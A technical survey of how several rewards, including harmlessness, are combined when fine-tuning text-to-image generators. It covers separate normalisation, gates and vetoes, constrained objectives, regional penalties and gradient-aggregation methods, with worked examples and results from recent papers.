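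Lyu and colleagues also tested whether changing one weight in the plain sum could achieve the same result. Increasing PickScore's weight from 1 to 4, 7 or 10 raised PickScore but made spelling and colour worse. Separate normalisation achieved a better balance than any of these settings. The researchers did not adjust the other two weights independently, so the test does not rule out a better fixed combination.

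*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests GDPO more directly on image generators and also changes the fidelity reward. Like the TIFA benchmark, the new reward scores a picture using questions about the prompt, 18.5 on average, but some questions depend on others. If the picture contains no cat, the question of whether the cat is red automatically counts as a no.

On FLUX.1-dev, training on PickScore alone lowered fidelity by 1.1%, and training on fidelity alone raised it by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both with GDPO raised fidelity by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. The combined run improved fidelity more than the fidelity-only run did after the same number of steps, which shows that improving one of these qualities did not require sacrificing the other.

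This improvement owes more to the choice of rewards than to GDPO. When Ban and colleagues trained on the same two rewards with a plain weighted sum, a Gemini judge preferred GDPO's pictures only 51.3% of the time across 1,000 prompts. Chance alone would usually give between 47% and 53%. They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a sum of four general scorers (PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), with weights that balanced their scales. The judge preferred the result to the untuned model only 38.2% of the time, which Ban and colleagues attribute to the four scorers' shared bias towards attractive pictures. People who compared pictures without seeing the judge's verdicts preferred the model trained on fidelity and PickScore to the four-scorer model in 70.2% of votes, but to the untuned model in only 55.9%.

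Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Ban and colleagues included a harmlessness reward, and Ban and colleagues removed unsafe prompts from their data. *Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation* (2026) also applies GDPO to a diffusion model, but for medical images. It first multiplies each score by a gate that can suppress it.

### Harmlessness on the same scale as fidelity

Separate normalisation can cause problems when one of the rewards is harmlessness. In the earlier example of a gory accident scene, images A and B show the gore, C leaves it out, and D shows little of what the user asked for.

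| Image of the accident scene | Fidelity | Harmlessness | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | −0.56 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | −1.30 | −0.44 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | +1.30 | +0.44 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | +0.56 | −0.30 |

The plain sum works well here because it discourages both gory pictures and favours C, the safe version of the scene. Separate normalisation also ranks C first, but it reinforces A, a picture the developer has ruled out. The harmlessness scores had the wider spread, so putting the two rewards on one scale reduced their influence. A weight above 1.3 on harmlessness would correct the result for this group, but the weight needed varies with the spread of scores for each prompt.

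The result is worse for the bowl of fruit. Suppose four harmless pictures of it have the same fidelity scores as before, and the safety classifier gives the first two 0.98 and the other two 0.99. Normalising turns these safety scores into −1 and +1, so the last column is the same as for the accident scene. The model learns most strongly from a picture with a fidelity of 0.4, and second most from the one with 0.9. The plain sum would have ranked the pictures by fidelity, because a safety difference of 0.01 hardly affects the totals.

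*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves that with a single reward, the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt. With several rewards, adding them together before normalising gives some protection, since a reward that hardly varies adds little variation to the total. Normalising each reward separately removes that protection, but a developer could restore some of it by leaving out any reward whose spread falls below the scorer's known error.

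### Filtering out outputs that divide the rewards

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, a June 2026 paper from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, address the conflicts that remain after GDPO has normalised the rewards. If an output has an advantage of +1 on one reward and −1.07 on another, the sum is close to zero, and the model learns almost nothing from it. GD2PO removes such outputs from the update. Its strict version drops any output whose advantages have opposite signs. A milder version calculates

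|Σ wₖAₖ| / Σ |wₖAₖ|

where Aₖ is the advantage on reward k, and drops the output if the result is below a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.8. The ratio is 1 when all the advantages point the same way and near 0 when they cancel. GD2PO also scales down the whole update for a prompt according to the share of outputs it has kept.

In the original four-image example, both versions would drop A and D, whose ratios are 0.03 and 0.23. The model would then learn to produce more images like B, which is faithful and of average beauty, and fewer like C, which is below average on both counts. Training would no longer reinforce attractive but unfaithful images like D, as it did with separate normalisation alone.

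Filtering is less useful for the accident scene. Every image is above average on one reward and below average on the other, and none has a ratio above 0.3. Both versions of the filter would discard the whole group, so the model would not learn to prefer the safe version of the scene. Filtering suits prompts where some outputs score well on every reward, but when a prompt asks for something harmful, the developer needs the model to learn to handle the conflict between rewards.

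GD2PO's experiments also used language models. One trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, a pair with an obvious parallel in images. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the average of the two scores over three test sets was 5.43 for GRPO, 5.60 for GDPO and 5.70 for the strict version of GD2PO. On a smaller model, GRPO and GDPO both scored 5.76, and the strict version scored 5.81. Helpfulness and harmlessness mostly rose together. But the researchers used the same reward models for training and testing, so a held-out judge might have found smaller gains. Outputs with conflicting advantages were often concentrated early in training on the tool-calling tasks, but they persisted throughout training on helpfulness and harmlessness.

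### Whether weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front

Optimisation textbooks raise a more general objection, that weighted sums cannot find some of the best compromises. Suppose the model could also produce an image E with a fidelity of 0.5 and an aesthetic score of 6.5. Neither B (1 and 6) nor D (0 and 7.5) beats E on both scores, so E is on the Pareto front of single images. But no choice of weights gives E the highest total, because if fidelity has weight w and the aesthetic score has weight 1, E beats B only when w is below 1 and beats D only when w is above 2.

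The objection is much weaker for a generator, because it produces a distribution of images. A model that splits its output evenly between B and D has an average fidelity of 0.5, the same as E, and an average aesthetic score of 6.75, which is higher than E's. So among all possible distributions, always drawing E is not on the Pareto front.

The same reasoning works in general. Write J(p) for the list of average rewards that a distribution p achieves. If one distribution supplies a fraction λ of the images and another supplies the rest, then

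J(λp + (1 − λ)p′) = λJ(p) + (1 − λ)J(p′)

Every point on the straight line between two attainable results is therefore also attainable, so the set of attainable results is convex. At any point on the front of a convex set, there is a line (or a plane, with three rewards) that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives non-negative weights for which no attainable result has a higher weighted sum than that point.

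*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this for decision processes where the policy can be random, as in a diffusion model. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) adds that deterministic policies can reach the corners of the set. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can optimise any score that improves whenever one objective does. In the example, mixtures of B and D cover the whole front.

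The result depends on allowing every possible distribution. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats whether the result holds as a question to settle separately for each class of policies. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters is a restricted class, and it may be unable to represent an even mixture of two very different styles. A developer could get around this by tuning two models and choosing between them at random for each request, but would have to store both. Training also stops before it reaches the best possible model, so even the right weights may not lead to the point they define. GDPO does not maximise one fixed weighted sum, because its effective weights change with every prompt.

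Averages can also be the wrong thing to optimise. A user who wants one decent poster may prefer E to an even chance of B or D. A model that makes a mildly risky picture every time can have the same average harmlessness score as one that makes a terrible picture once in a thousand attempts, so no set of weights on the averages will distinguish the two. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that weighted sums do not always express what a user wants.

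Even when a suitable set of weights exists, the developer has to find it. Without a KL penalty, the ideal model in the four-image example draws only D if the weight on raw fidelity is below 1.5 and only B if it is above. At exactly 1.5, every mixture of the two has the same total, so the weights do not determine which mixture training will produce. A KL penalty makes the switch from D to B gradual, but then the result also depends on the strength of the penalty.

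In real training runs, changing a reward's weight can also have surprisingly little effect. When the NVIDIA researchers lowered the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. Brevity was so much easier to learn than correct mathematics that the model learned it first at every setting. The researchers got more predictable results by rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct. Other researchers adjust the weights during training.

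## Making harmlessness a condition, a veto or a constraint

A weighted sum lets high scores on other rewards offset harm. If harmlessness runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of w, a fully harmful picture can still beat a harmless one if its weighted total on the other rewards is more than w higher. In the accident scene, image A shows the gore and has a fidelity of 0.9, while C leaves the gore out and has a fidelity of 0.4. With both weights at 1, C wins by 1.4 to 0.9. But if the developer adds an aesthetic reward, also with a weight of 1, on which A scores 6.5 and C scores 5.5, A wins by 7.4 to 6.9 and training favours the gory picture.

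A higher weight increases the penalty for harmful images, but it also lets tiny differences in safety score affect the reward on benign prompts. At a weight of 20, a difference of 0.01 between the safety classifier's scores for two pictures of fruit bowls counts for 0.2 points, as much as the fidelity gap between images A and B. Harmlessness should count heavily when some of the pictures are harmful and hardly at all when none are, and one fixed weight can't do both.

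### Moving the target for unsafe prompts

*SafeDiffusion-R1* changes the text that the reward compares with a picture. It uses the second version of HPS, which encodes a picture and a text as vectors of length one, z_I and z_T. Their dot product z_I·z_T is the cosine of the angle between them and measures how well the picture and text match.

To find a safer target for unsafe prompts, the researchers encode a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and a few unsafe ones. They subtract the average unsafe encoding from the average safe one and scale the result to length one. This vector, v, points from unsafe towards safe. A prompt counts as unsafe if z_T·v is negative, and its pictures then receive the reward

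r = z_I·z′, where z′ = (z_T + 0.5·v) / ‖z_T + 0.5·v‖

The generator still receives the user's original prompt; only the scoring target changes. For a prompt with z_T·v = −0.2, the target rotates by about 29 degrees.

Multiplied out, the reward is z_I·z_T + 0.5·z_I·v, divided by a number that depends on the prompt but not on the picture. GRPO's normalisation within the group cancels that divisor. The reward is therefore still a weighted sum of the match with the original prompt and half the match with the safety direction, but the safety weight drops to zero on prompts that count as safe. (The paper's pseudocode instead applies the shift to every prompt.) The noise problem should therefore not arise for a bowl of fruit, and in the accident scene fidelity still helps C to beat D. But a harmful picture can still score highest if it matches the prompt closely enough.

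The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 GenEval-style prompts. A full run took about 72 GPU-hours on eight GPUs. They tested safety on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A classifier labeled each picture as inappropriate or not, and a separate detector counted exposed body parts.

| Model | Inappropriate pictures | Body parts detected | Excluding feet, bellies and armpits |
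|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.9% | 646 | 304 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 18.07% | 31 | 4 |
| Stricter variant, without the safe phrases | 33.43% | 15 | 3 |

The two headline results in the paper's abstract, 18.07% and 15 detections, come from different models. The stricter variant had fewer detections almost entirely because it showed fewer feet, bellies and armpits, and it did much worse on other kinds of harm. The main model also improved in categories that its unsafe training prompts did not target, such as violence, where inappropriate pictures fell from 46.3% to 17.3%. The safe phrases are general enough to explain some of this, since "appropriate image" excludes more than nudity.

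The overall GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Training on the nudity prompts alone raised it only to 44.12%, so most of the gain came from adding prompts that resemble the test. Counting fell slightly, from 31.6% to 30.0%. On ordinary captions, the match between picture and text barely changed, but FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. The researchers attribute this to training on generated pictures, which differ from the photographs FID uses for comparison. That may be right, but other safety-tuned models had lower TIFA scores, so a steady text-match score is only weak evidence that the tuning did no harm.

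A comparison of reward designs shows why the target has to move towards something, not just away from unsafe prompts. Rewarding pictures only for not matching unsafe prompts cut the average unsafe score on nudity prompts from 0.99 to 0.018, but the model collapsed into producing structureless images. Rewarding them for both matching safe prompts and avoiding unsafe ones kept the pictures intact but left an unsafe score of 0.246. Moving the target reduced the score to 0.002. However, the choice of phrases matters a great deal. One version's GenEval score fell to 10.8% when the set of safe phrases was larger and more varied.

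Moving the target also means that a rising reward is no longer evidence of prompt fidelity, because the model can raise its score on an unsafe prompt by drawing something the user did not ask for. GenEval does not test fidelity on unsafe prompts, since all its prompts are benign. A suitable test would check how many harmless details of an unsafe prompt, such as the people, the setting and the time of day, appear in the picture. *SafeDiffusion-R1* claims that such details are kept, but supports this mainly with example pictures. Sorting prompts by the sign of a single number is another weak point. If a request for a medical drawing were misclassified as unsafe, training would pull the model away from a legitimate picture.

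### Gates and vetoes

A gate makes one reward count only when a condition holds. The NVIDIA researchers used a gate when they rewarded a language model's short answers only if they were correct. In the original four-image example, where A and B follow the prompt and D is the most attractive, a developer could count the aesthetic score only when fidelity is 1:

R = fidelity + fidelity × aesthetic score

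The table compares the resulting advantages with those from the plain sum. The last column uses a softer rule, explained below.

| Image | Fidelity | Aesthetic score | Gated reward | Advantage: plain sum | Advantage: gate | Advantage: one-sided veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 6 | −0.63 | +0.84 | +0.34 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 7 | +0.63 | +1.15 | +1.45 |
| C | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | −1.26 | −0.99 | −1.18 |
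| D | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | +1.26 | −0.99 | −0.62 |

The gate moves D from the highest advantage to the joint lowest. No rescaling of the aesthetic score can undo this, because D's beauty is multiplied by zero. But the difference between passing and failing now accounts for most of the spread, so B's lead over A shrinks from 1.26 to 0.31. If no image in the group had a fidelity of 1, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

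Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used both gates and vetoes to tune FLUX.2-dev, a flow model with 32 billion parameters. Their three main rewards were a general preference score, the share of requested content that a vision-language model found in the picture, and a checklist of unwanted additions, such as clutter in a picture that should be minimalist. The preference score came from either PickScore or a scorer they had trained on about five million votes. They normalised each reward separately across the whole training batch rather than within each group, so tiny reward differences between images for the same prompt stay small.

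The checklist of unwanted additions suits only some prompts. A user who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy to find flowers beside it. A language model therefore labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the checklist counted only for strict ones. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, they agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

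The vetoes target reward hacking. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a tuned model and found two recurring faults: garbled lettering that nobody had requested, and photographic realism in pictures that should have had another style. They built a detector for each and changed the normalised preference score z to

z − v·max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if a detector finds a fault that matters for this prompt, and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture thus loses any positive preference score but keeps a negative one, and avoiding the fault earns nothing extra.

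The table's last column applies this rule to the four images, treating them as the whole batch and a fidelity of 0 as the fault. D loses its positive aesthetic score of 1.60, while C keeps its negative score of −0.53. Advantages are now positive for both faithful images and negative for both unfaithful ones. Unlike the gate, the veto still ranks D above C, because it removes D's reward for beauty but keeps C's penalty for plainness.

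Ban and colleagues compared the designs by having a Gemini model judge each tuned model's pictures against the untuned model's on 1,000 prompts.

| Design | Win rate, with their own preference scorer | Win rate, with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted additions checked on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Unwanted additions checked on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Fault detectors added to the reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
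| Fault detectors used as vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The bottom two rows are the best direct evidence here against simply adding a safeguard to the sum. The same detectors helped far more as vetoes than as an extra reward, perhaps because the extra reward gave the model another score to exploit. Yet the model with vetoes did slightly worse than the one trained without any fault detectors (second row). Averaging the weights of those two models gave the best result, 66.0%. In blind votes by users, the averaged model had a rating of 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the untuned one. All the designs were trained with a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

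A safety classifier could fill the same role, although Ban and colleagues did not use a detector for harmful content. In the accident scene, suppose fidelity counts only if the picture is harmless. The rewards for A, B, C and D are then 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.2, and the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, +1.51 and +0.30. Training discourages both gory pictures equally and favours C. With the bowl of fruit, every picture passes, so the reward depends only on fidelity, and a classifier score of 0.98 has the same effect as 0.99.

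Under a gate, a blank canvas would score zero, the same as a gory picture, so a developer who prefers the blank canvas has to score harmful pictures below zero. A gate also makes the classifier's mistakes more damaging than they would be in a sum. If the classifier wrongly flagged a faithful picture of a swimmer, the picture would lose its entire reward instead of only the points for harmlessness, and the model might then learn to leave swimmers out.

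### A limit on harm with an adjustable price

Developers may find it easier to say how much harm they will accept than how many aesthetic points harm is worth. A constrained objective uses that limit directly:

maximise E[r] − β·KL(p ‖ q), subject to E[h] ≤ b

Here r is the quality reward, h a harm score from 0 to 1, and b the highest average harm allowed. As before, p is the tuned model's distribution and q the original's. The standard method introduces a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, and combines the objective and the limit in a Lagrangian:

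L(p, λ) = E[r] − β·KL(p ‖ q) − λ·(E[h] − b)

Training alternates between two updates. With λ fixed, the algorithm changes the generator to increase L. It then measures the average harm in the generator's new pictures and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average harm − b))

where η is a step size. While harm exceeds the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once harm is below the limit, λ falls and quality regains influence.

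For any fixed λ, the generator is maximising r − λh, a weighted sum. The constraint therefore still trades quality against harm, but it sets the weight λ automatically. If the developer doubled the scale of the quality reward, λ would rise to compensate without being retuned by hand.

In the accident scene, suppose the original model draws A, B, C and D equally often, the quality reward is fidelity, and β is 0.2. Without a limit, the ideal tuned model would show gore in 92% of its pictures. Let the limit be 5% and η be 0.5. If the generator reaches its ideal after each update, λ rises from 0 to 0.44, 0.70 and 0.81, and the gory share falls to 58%, 27% and 18%. The share reaches 5% when λ is about 1.09. A limit of 1% would need a λ of about 1.42, and no finite λ would remove the gore entirely. Among the harmless pictures, C remains 2.7 times as common as D throughout, so the limit doesn't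 reduce fidelity more than it has to.

Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, apply constraints to both reward tuning and the combination of several pretrained models. For reward tuning, the objective is to stay as close as possible to the original model while the average of each reward reaches a chosen threshold:

minimise KL(p ‖ q), subject to E[rᵢ] ≥ bᵢ for every reward i

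Each reward has its own multiplier, and the solution is the original distribution with each picture's probability multiplied by exp(Σλᵢrᵢ), then rescaled. The developer chooses thresholds instead of weights. Thresholds suit harmlessness, where an average of 0.99 has a fairly clear meaning, better than PickScore, where few people could say what an average of 23 guarantees.

In an earlier paper, *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024) limited how far a model may be from several data sets. They proved that, over all possible distributions, the Lagrangian method finds the best constrained model, provided that some model can meet every limit with room to spare. If no model can, the multiplier keeps rising and the quality reward loses all influence. The best model in their setting is a mixture of the data sets, and the multipliers determine the shares.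 With one constraint and a multiplier of 0.5, for example, the constrained set supplies a third of the mixture. In experiments on images, their method made a model draw under-represented classes more often. It also adapted a pretrained model to new data without a significant loss of its original abilities. These results show that a multiplier can control a property of a model's whole output, but they don't involve harmful content or written prompts.

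Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026) explain in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* that alternating the two updates takes a lot of computation if the model is fully retrained after every change in λ, while stopping early leaves it fitted to a blend of old values. They instead train one network that accepts λ as an input and adjust λ during generation. After each denoising step, their algorithm predicts the finished samples, measures how far the samples' average breaks the limit, and updates λ for the next step. In a wireless-network test, the alternating method became competitive only with more than ten times as many outer training iterations. The other tests used a simple artificial distribution and investment portfolios, so it is unknown how much computation the method would save for image generators.

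#### Why an average limit permits harmful pictures

Hadou and colleagues chose average limits because averages let some samples compensate for others. For example, users of a wireless network who interfere with one another can take turns, so that each gets enough capacity over time. This flexibility is a defect when the limit concerns harm, because harmless pictures do not make up for the harm to people who see the harmful ones. With a limit of 1%, a service that makes a million pictures may produce 10,000 harmful ones.

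Averaging over prompts can hide a high rate of harm on a small share of them. If 95% of the training prompts are benign and never produce harm, an overall limit of 1% allows harmful pictures on 20% of the remaining prompts. A developer can reduce this problem by setting separate limits for unsafe prompts or for each category of harm, each with its own multiplier.

A stricter approach constrains every sample. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) distinguishes limits on a distribution from limits on each sample, and trains a flow model to keep all its samples inside a permitted set. This works most naturally when a formula defines the set. For harmful pictures, a classifier would usually define it, so the protection would be no better than the classifier's judgements.

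Between these two options lies a limit on the worst cases. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, use conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost among the worst outcomes. For the worst share s, it equals

CVaR = the minimum over τ of { τ + E[max(h − τ, 0)] / s }

where the best τ is the cost at which the worst share begins. Suppose one model gives every picture a harm score of 0.01, while another gives 99 pictures in 100 a score of 0 and the last one a score of 1. Both average 0.01. For the worst 5% of pictures, the first model's CVaR is still 0.01, but the second's is 0.20, so a limit on CVaR can tell them apart.

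Liang and Yu combine the average and the CVaR in one objective and use it to steer Stable Diffusion during generation, without retraining the model. Their method improved the worst outcomes while keeping the average competitive with that of ordinary steering. But they used rewards for compressibility and aesthetics, and rare harmful pictures may be harder to control. The worst 0.1% of 1,000 pictures is a single picture, so estimating such a small tail takes many samples.

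### Changing only the flagged region

Another way to protect fidelity is to limit how much of the picture safety tuning can change. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, penalise only changes outside the problem area. For each training prompt, the original model draws a picture I₀, and the model in training draws a picture I from the same starting noise. A detector marks the problem region in I₀ with a mask M, which is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. Training then maximises

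r(I, c) − β·‖(1 − M)·(I₀ − I)‖

where the last term measures how much the pixels outside the region have changed. The safety reward is minus the classifier's score for explicit content. The mask can come from the same classifier, by finding the pixels that most affect its score, so the method does not require people to mark regions by hand.

Xing and colleagues built on DRaFT and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 50,000 neutral prompts that tended to produce sexualised pictures. For testing, they collected other neutral prompts with the same tendency, such as a request for a statue of a mermaid. Eleven people compared the tuned and original models' pictures for each of 100 test prompts. A picture counted as better or worse if the gap in votes was large enough.

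| Method | Safety better | Safety worse | Prompt match or artifacts worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD (steering only) | 63% | 8% | 41% |
| DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |

Adding the regional penalty to DRaFT halved the damage to other qualities and improved safety. Focus-N-Fix and DRaFT share an algorithm and a reward, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect unusually well. In a separate automatic test on 1,632 varied prompts, Focus-N-Fix also lost significantly less prompt fidelity than DRaFT in several categories, including positioning. But Focus-N-Fix still made a quarter of the pictures worse in some other respect. Its test prompts also did not ask for sexual content, so the results cover accidental harm, where safety and fidelity are compatible, but not requests for harmful pictures.

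The finished model needs no masks and takes no longer to generate a picture, but training also requires a second picture and a mask for every example. The method works only for faults in a specific part of the picture. A detector can mark an exposed torso, but it can't easily mark the place where a missing dog should be, and an unpleasant style covers the whole picture.

### Leaving the generator frozen

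Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the generator's parameters unchanged and train a small separate policy to intervene while it works. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy has about 0.8 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of the generator's denoising network. It acts at every fifth of the 50 denoising steps. At each of these steps, it receives summary statistics of the half-finished picture and an estimate of how harmful the finished picture will be, then chooses a strength a between 0 and 1. The program replaces the generator's predicted noise ε with

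ε − 3·a·d

where d is an unsafe direction. To find d, the program compares the noise predictions for the user's prompt and for an unsafe concept. It keeps only the components where both push the same way, and it never subtracts more than the prompt itself contributes. At a = 0, the generator works normally.

The policy receives a small reward whenever the estimated harm falls, minus costs for strong interventions and for moving away from the original path. For the finished picture, it receives

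aesthetic score − harm score + 0.5 × prompt match

This is another weighted sum, and on the usual ten-point scale one aesthetic point would offset the largest possible harm score. The sum is less dangerous here because the policy can only weaken the unsafe direction, though the policy can still leave harmful content in place for a higher aesthetic score.

On 647 I2P prompts, Han and Lee's method cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's share of harmful pictures from 41% to 21%. A held-out detector measured a similar drop, from 43% to 20%. FID worsened from 14.43 to 15.76, and the CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.30. SAFREE, an existing training-free safeguard, also reached 21%, but with a worse FID of 17.12 and a CLIP score of 0.29. The clearest advantage of Han and Lee's method over SAFREE on these prompts is therefore that it preserves quality better.

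The worst cases improved less than the average. Han and Lee repeatedly drew batches of 25 pictures and recorded the highest harm score in each. The average of these maximums fell from 0.95 to 0.68, still above their 0.5 threshold for harm. A user who made 25 pictures from such prompts could still expect at least one to be harmful, even though the overall rate had halved.

Han and Lee also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The full method's harmful rate was 19% in this comparison, slightly lower than in the main results. Without the reward for the finished picture, the harmful rate was 22%, FID rose to 18.43, and the CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.27. Without the rewards at intermediate steps, the harmful rate was 31%. The final reward thus mainly protected picture quality, and the intermediate rewards trained the policy when to intervene.

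Han and Lee trained each policy on a single GPU, but running it adds time to every picture. Intervening at every fifth step took 2.05 seconds per picture. Intervening at every step lowered the harmful rate to 17% but took 4.35 seconds, while intervening at every sixth step took a third of a second less than at every fifth and raised the rate to 34%. Each generator needs its own policy, and it is protected only when that policy is running, because the generator itself is unchanged. The policy also chooses one strength for one direction at each step, which Han and Lee acknowledge may not be enough for a prompt that combines several kinds of harm.

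## Combining the gradients of several rewards

A weighted sum merges the rewards before the algorithm works out how to change the model. The algorithm can instead compute a gradient for each reward, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that reward fastest, and then merge the gradients. It can then check whether an update would lower any of the rewards. A small step raises a reward if the angle between the step and that reward's gradient is less than 90 degrees, and lowers it if the angle is greater.

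Suppose the aesthetic gradient has length 10, the fidelity gradient has length 1, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. In coordinates they are (10, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), and their sum is (9.5, 0.87). The longer aesthetic gradient dominates the sum, which lies 115 degrees from the fidelity gradient, so the update makes fidelity worse. If the algorithm first scales both gradients to length 1, their average is (0.25, 0.43), which lies 60 degrees from each and improves both rewards.

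When two gradients have equal length, a small step along their average lowers neither reward, but with more than two gradients it can lower one. If four gradients of length 1 point the same way and a fifth lies 120 degrees from them, the average of all five is 106 degrees from the fifth, so a small step along it lowers the fifth reward. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) gives the example of harmlessness as the fifth objective, outweighed by a cluster that includes helpfulness and coherence.

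### The minimum-norm rule

One way to avoid such conflicts is to choose the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise ‖Σ αₖgₖ‖, with every αₖ ≥ 0 and Σ αₖ = 1

Here gₖ is the gradient of reward k and αₖ is its weight. Jean-Antoine Désidéri described this rule in 2012 as the multiple-gradient descent algorithm. Sener and Koltun adapted it to large neural networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018).

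Unless the shortest combination, d, is zero, a small step along it improves every reward, because d·gₖ is at least ‖d‖² for each one. If d·gₖ were smaller for some reward, shifting a little weight to that reward would make d shorter still, which is impossible. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses this inequality in its convergence proof. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes the rule equivalently as choosing, among all directions of a fixed length, the one that maximizes the smallest gain across the rewards. With the five gradients above, the rule gives the fifth a weight of one half and divides the other half among the rest, so d lies 60 degrees from all five.

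The result still depends on the gradients' lengths, as the case of aesthetics and fidelity shows.

| Update | Angle to aesthetic gradient | Angle to fidelity gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5° | 115° |
| Minimum-norm rule on the original gradients | 85° | 35° |
| Minimum-norm rule after scaling to length 1 | 60° | 60° |

Without scaling, the rule gives 95% of the weight to the shorter gradient. Vári-Kakas and colleagues warn that this can stall training, because a nearly satisfied objective has a short gradient and so gets most of the weight. In their two-dimensional test problem, whose two objectives share the same best point, the unscaled rule never reached that point, while the scaled rule took 319 steps and equal weighting took 1,201. But scaling discards information about how much improvement each objective still needs. When they tuned a small language model on four objectives,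 which did not include harmlessness, the scaled rule did no better than equal weights. Its answers beat the reference answers on helpfulness 55.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for equal weights.

The rule also doesn't determine which compromise is best. When d is zero, no small step improves every reward, and training stops. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) notes that every point on the Pareto front has this property, but points short of the front can have it too. Different aggregation rules tend to stop at different compromises, each better on some objectives and worse on others. Sener and Koltun point out that nobody can rank two such results without saying how much each objective matters. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that even a solution on the Pareto front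 may be unacceptable on a critical task.

### The DiffusionNFT loss

The best-documented use of the rule in image generation builds on DiffusionNFT, the method of Zheng and colleagues that trains on finished images without step probabilities. The algorithm takes an image x₀ that the model has made and mixes it with fresh noise x₁. The correct velocity at that point is v = x₁ − x₀. Let v_old be the prediction of the model that made the image and v_new the prediction of the model in training. The loss is

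r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_new and v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_new

Here r is the image's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the update. When β is 1, v⁺ is the new prediction, and v⁻ is its reflection on the other side of the old prediction. A good image, with r near 1, pulls the new prediction towards the velocity that leads to that image. A bad image, with r near 0, pulls v⁻ towards the velocity that leads to it, which pushes the new prediction away from that velocity. Both parts are necessary. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part for bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once.

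The reward r comes from the advantage A:

r = 1/2 + A / (2·A_max), with limits at 0 and 1

At the start of an update, when v_new equals v_old, the gradient from each image is proportional to 2r − 1, which equals A/A_max. An image with an average reward therefore has no effect, and one with twice the advantage of another gets twice the weight.

### How MARBLE balances the rewards

*MARBLE*, a May 2026 paper from Zhejiang University and the company HiThink, combines this loss with the minimum-norm rule. The researchers start from "specialist samples", their term for images that are informative about only some of the rewards. For example, a picture of a cat doesn't test lettering, and a sign with perfect lettering may look ordinary. They argue that when the rewards are summed, the irrelevant scores dilute the useful one.

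MARBLE gives each image a separate advantage for each reward, normalised across images generated from the same prompt, as GDPO does. It computes one gradient per reward from the same batch, scales every gradient to length 1 and applies the minimum-norm rule. It then multiplies the result by the average length of the original gradients, which restores a normal step size. Finally, it adds the gradient of the KL penalty, which is not included in the minimum-norm rule.

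With five rewards, this takes six backward passes through the network, including one for the penalty. To save time, MARBLE computes the weights only at every tenth step. In the nine steps between, it reuses them to form a single advantage,

Ā = Σ αₖAₖ

and makes one reward pass. The paper's Proposition 1 justifies the shortcut. The loss is a linear function of r, r is a linear function of the advantage, and the weights sum to 1. The gradient for Ā therefore equals the same weighted combination of the five separate gradients, provided no advantage reaches the limit A_max. The researchers set that limit at 5 and never saw training reach it.

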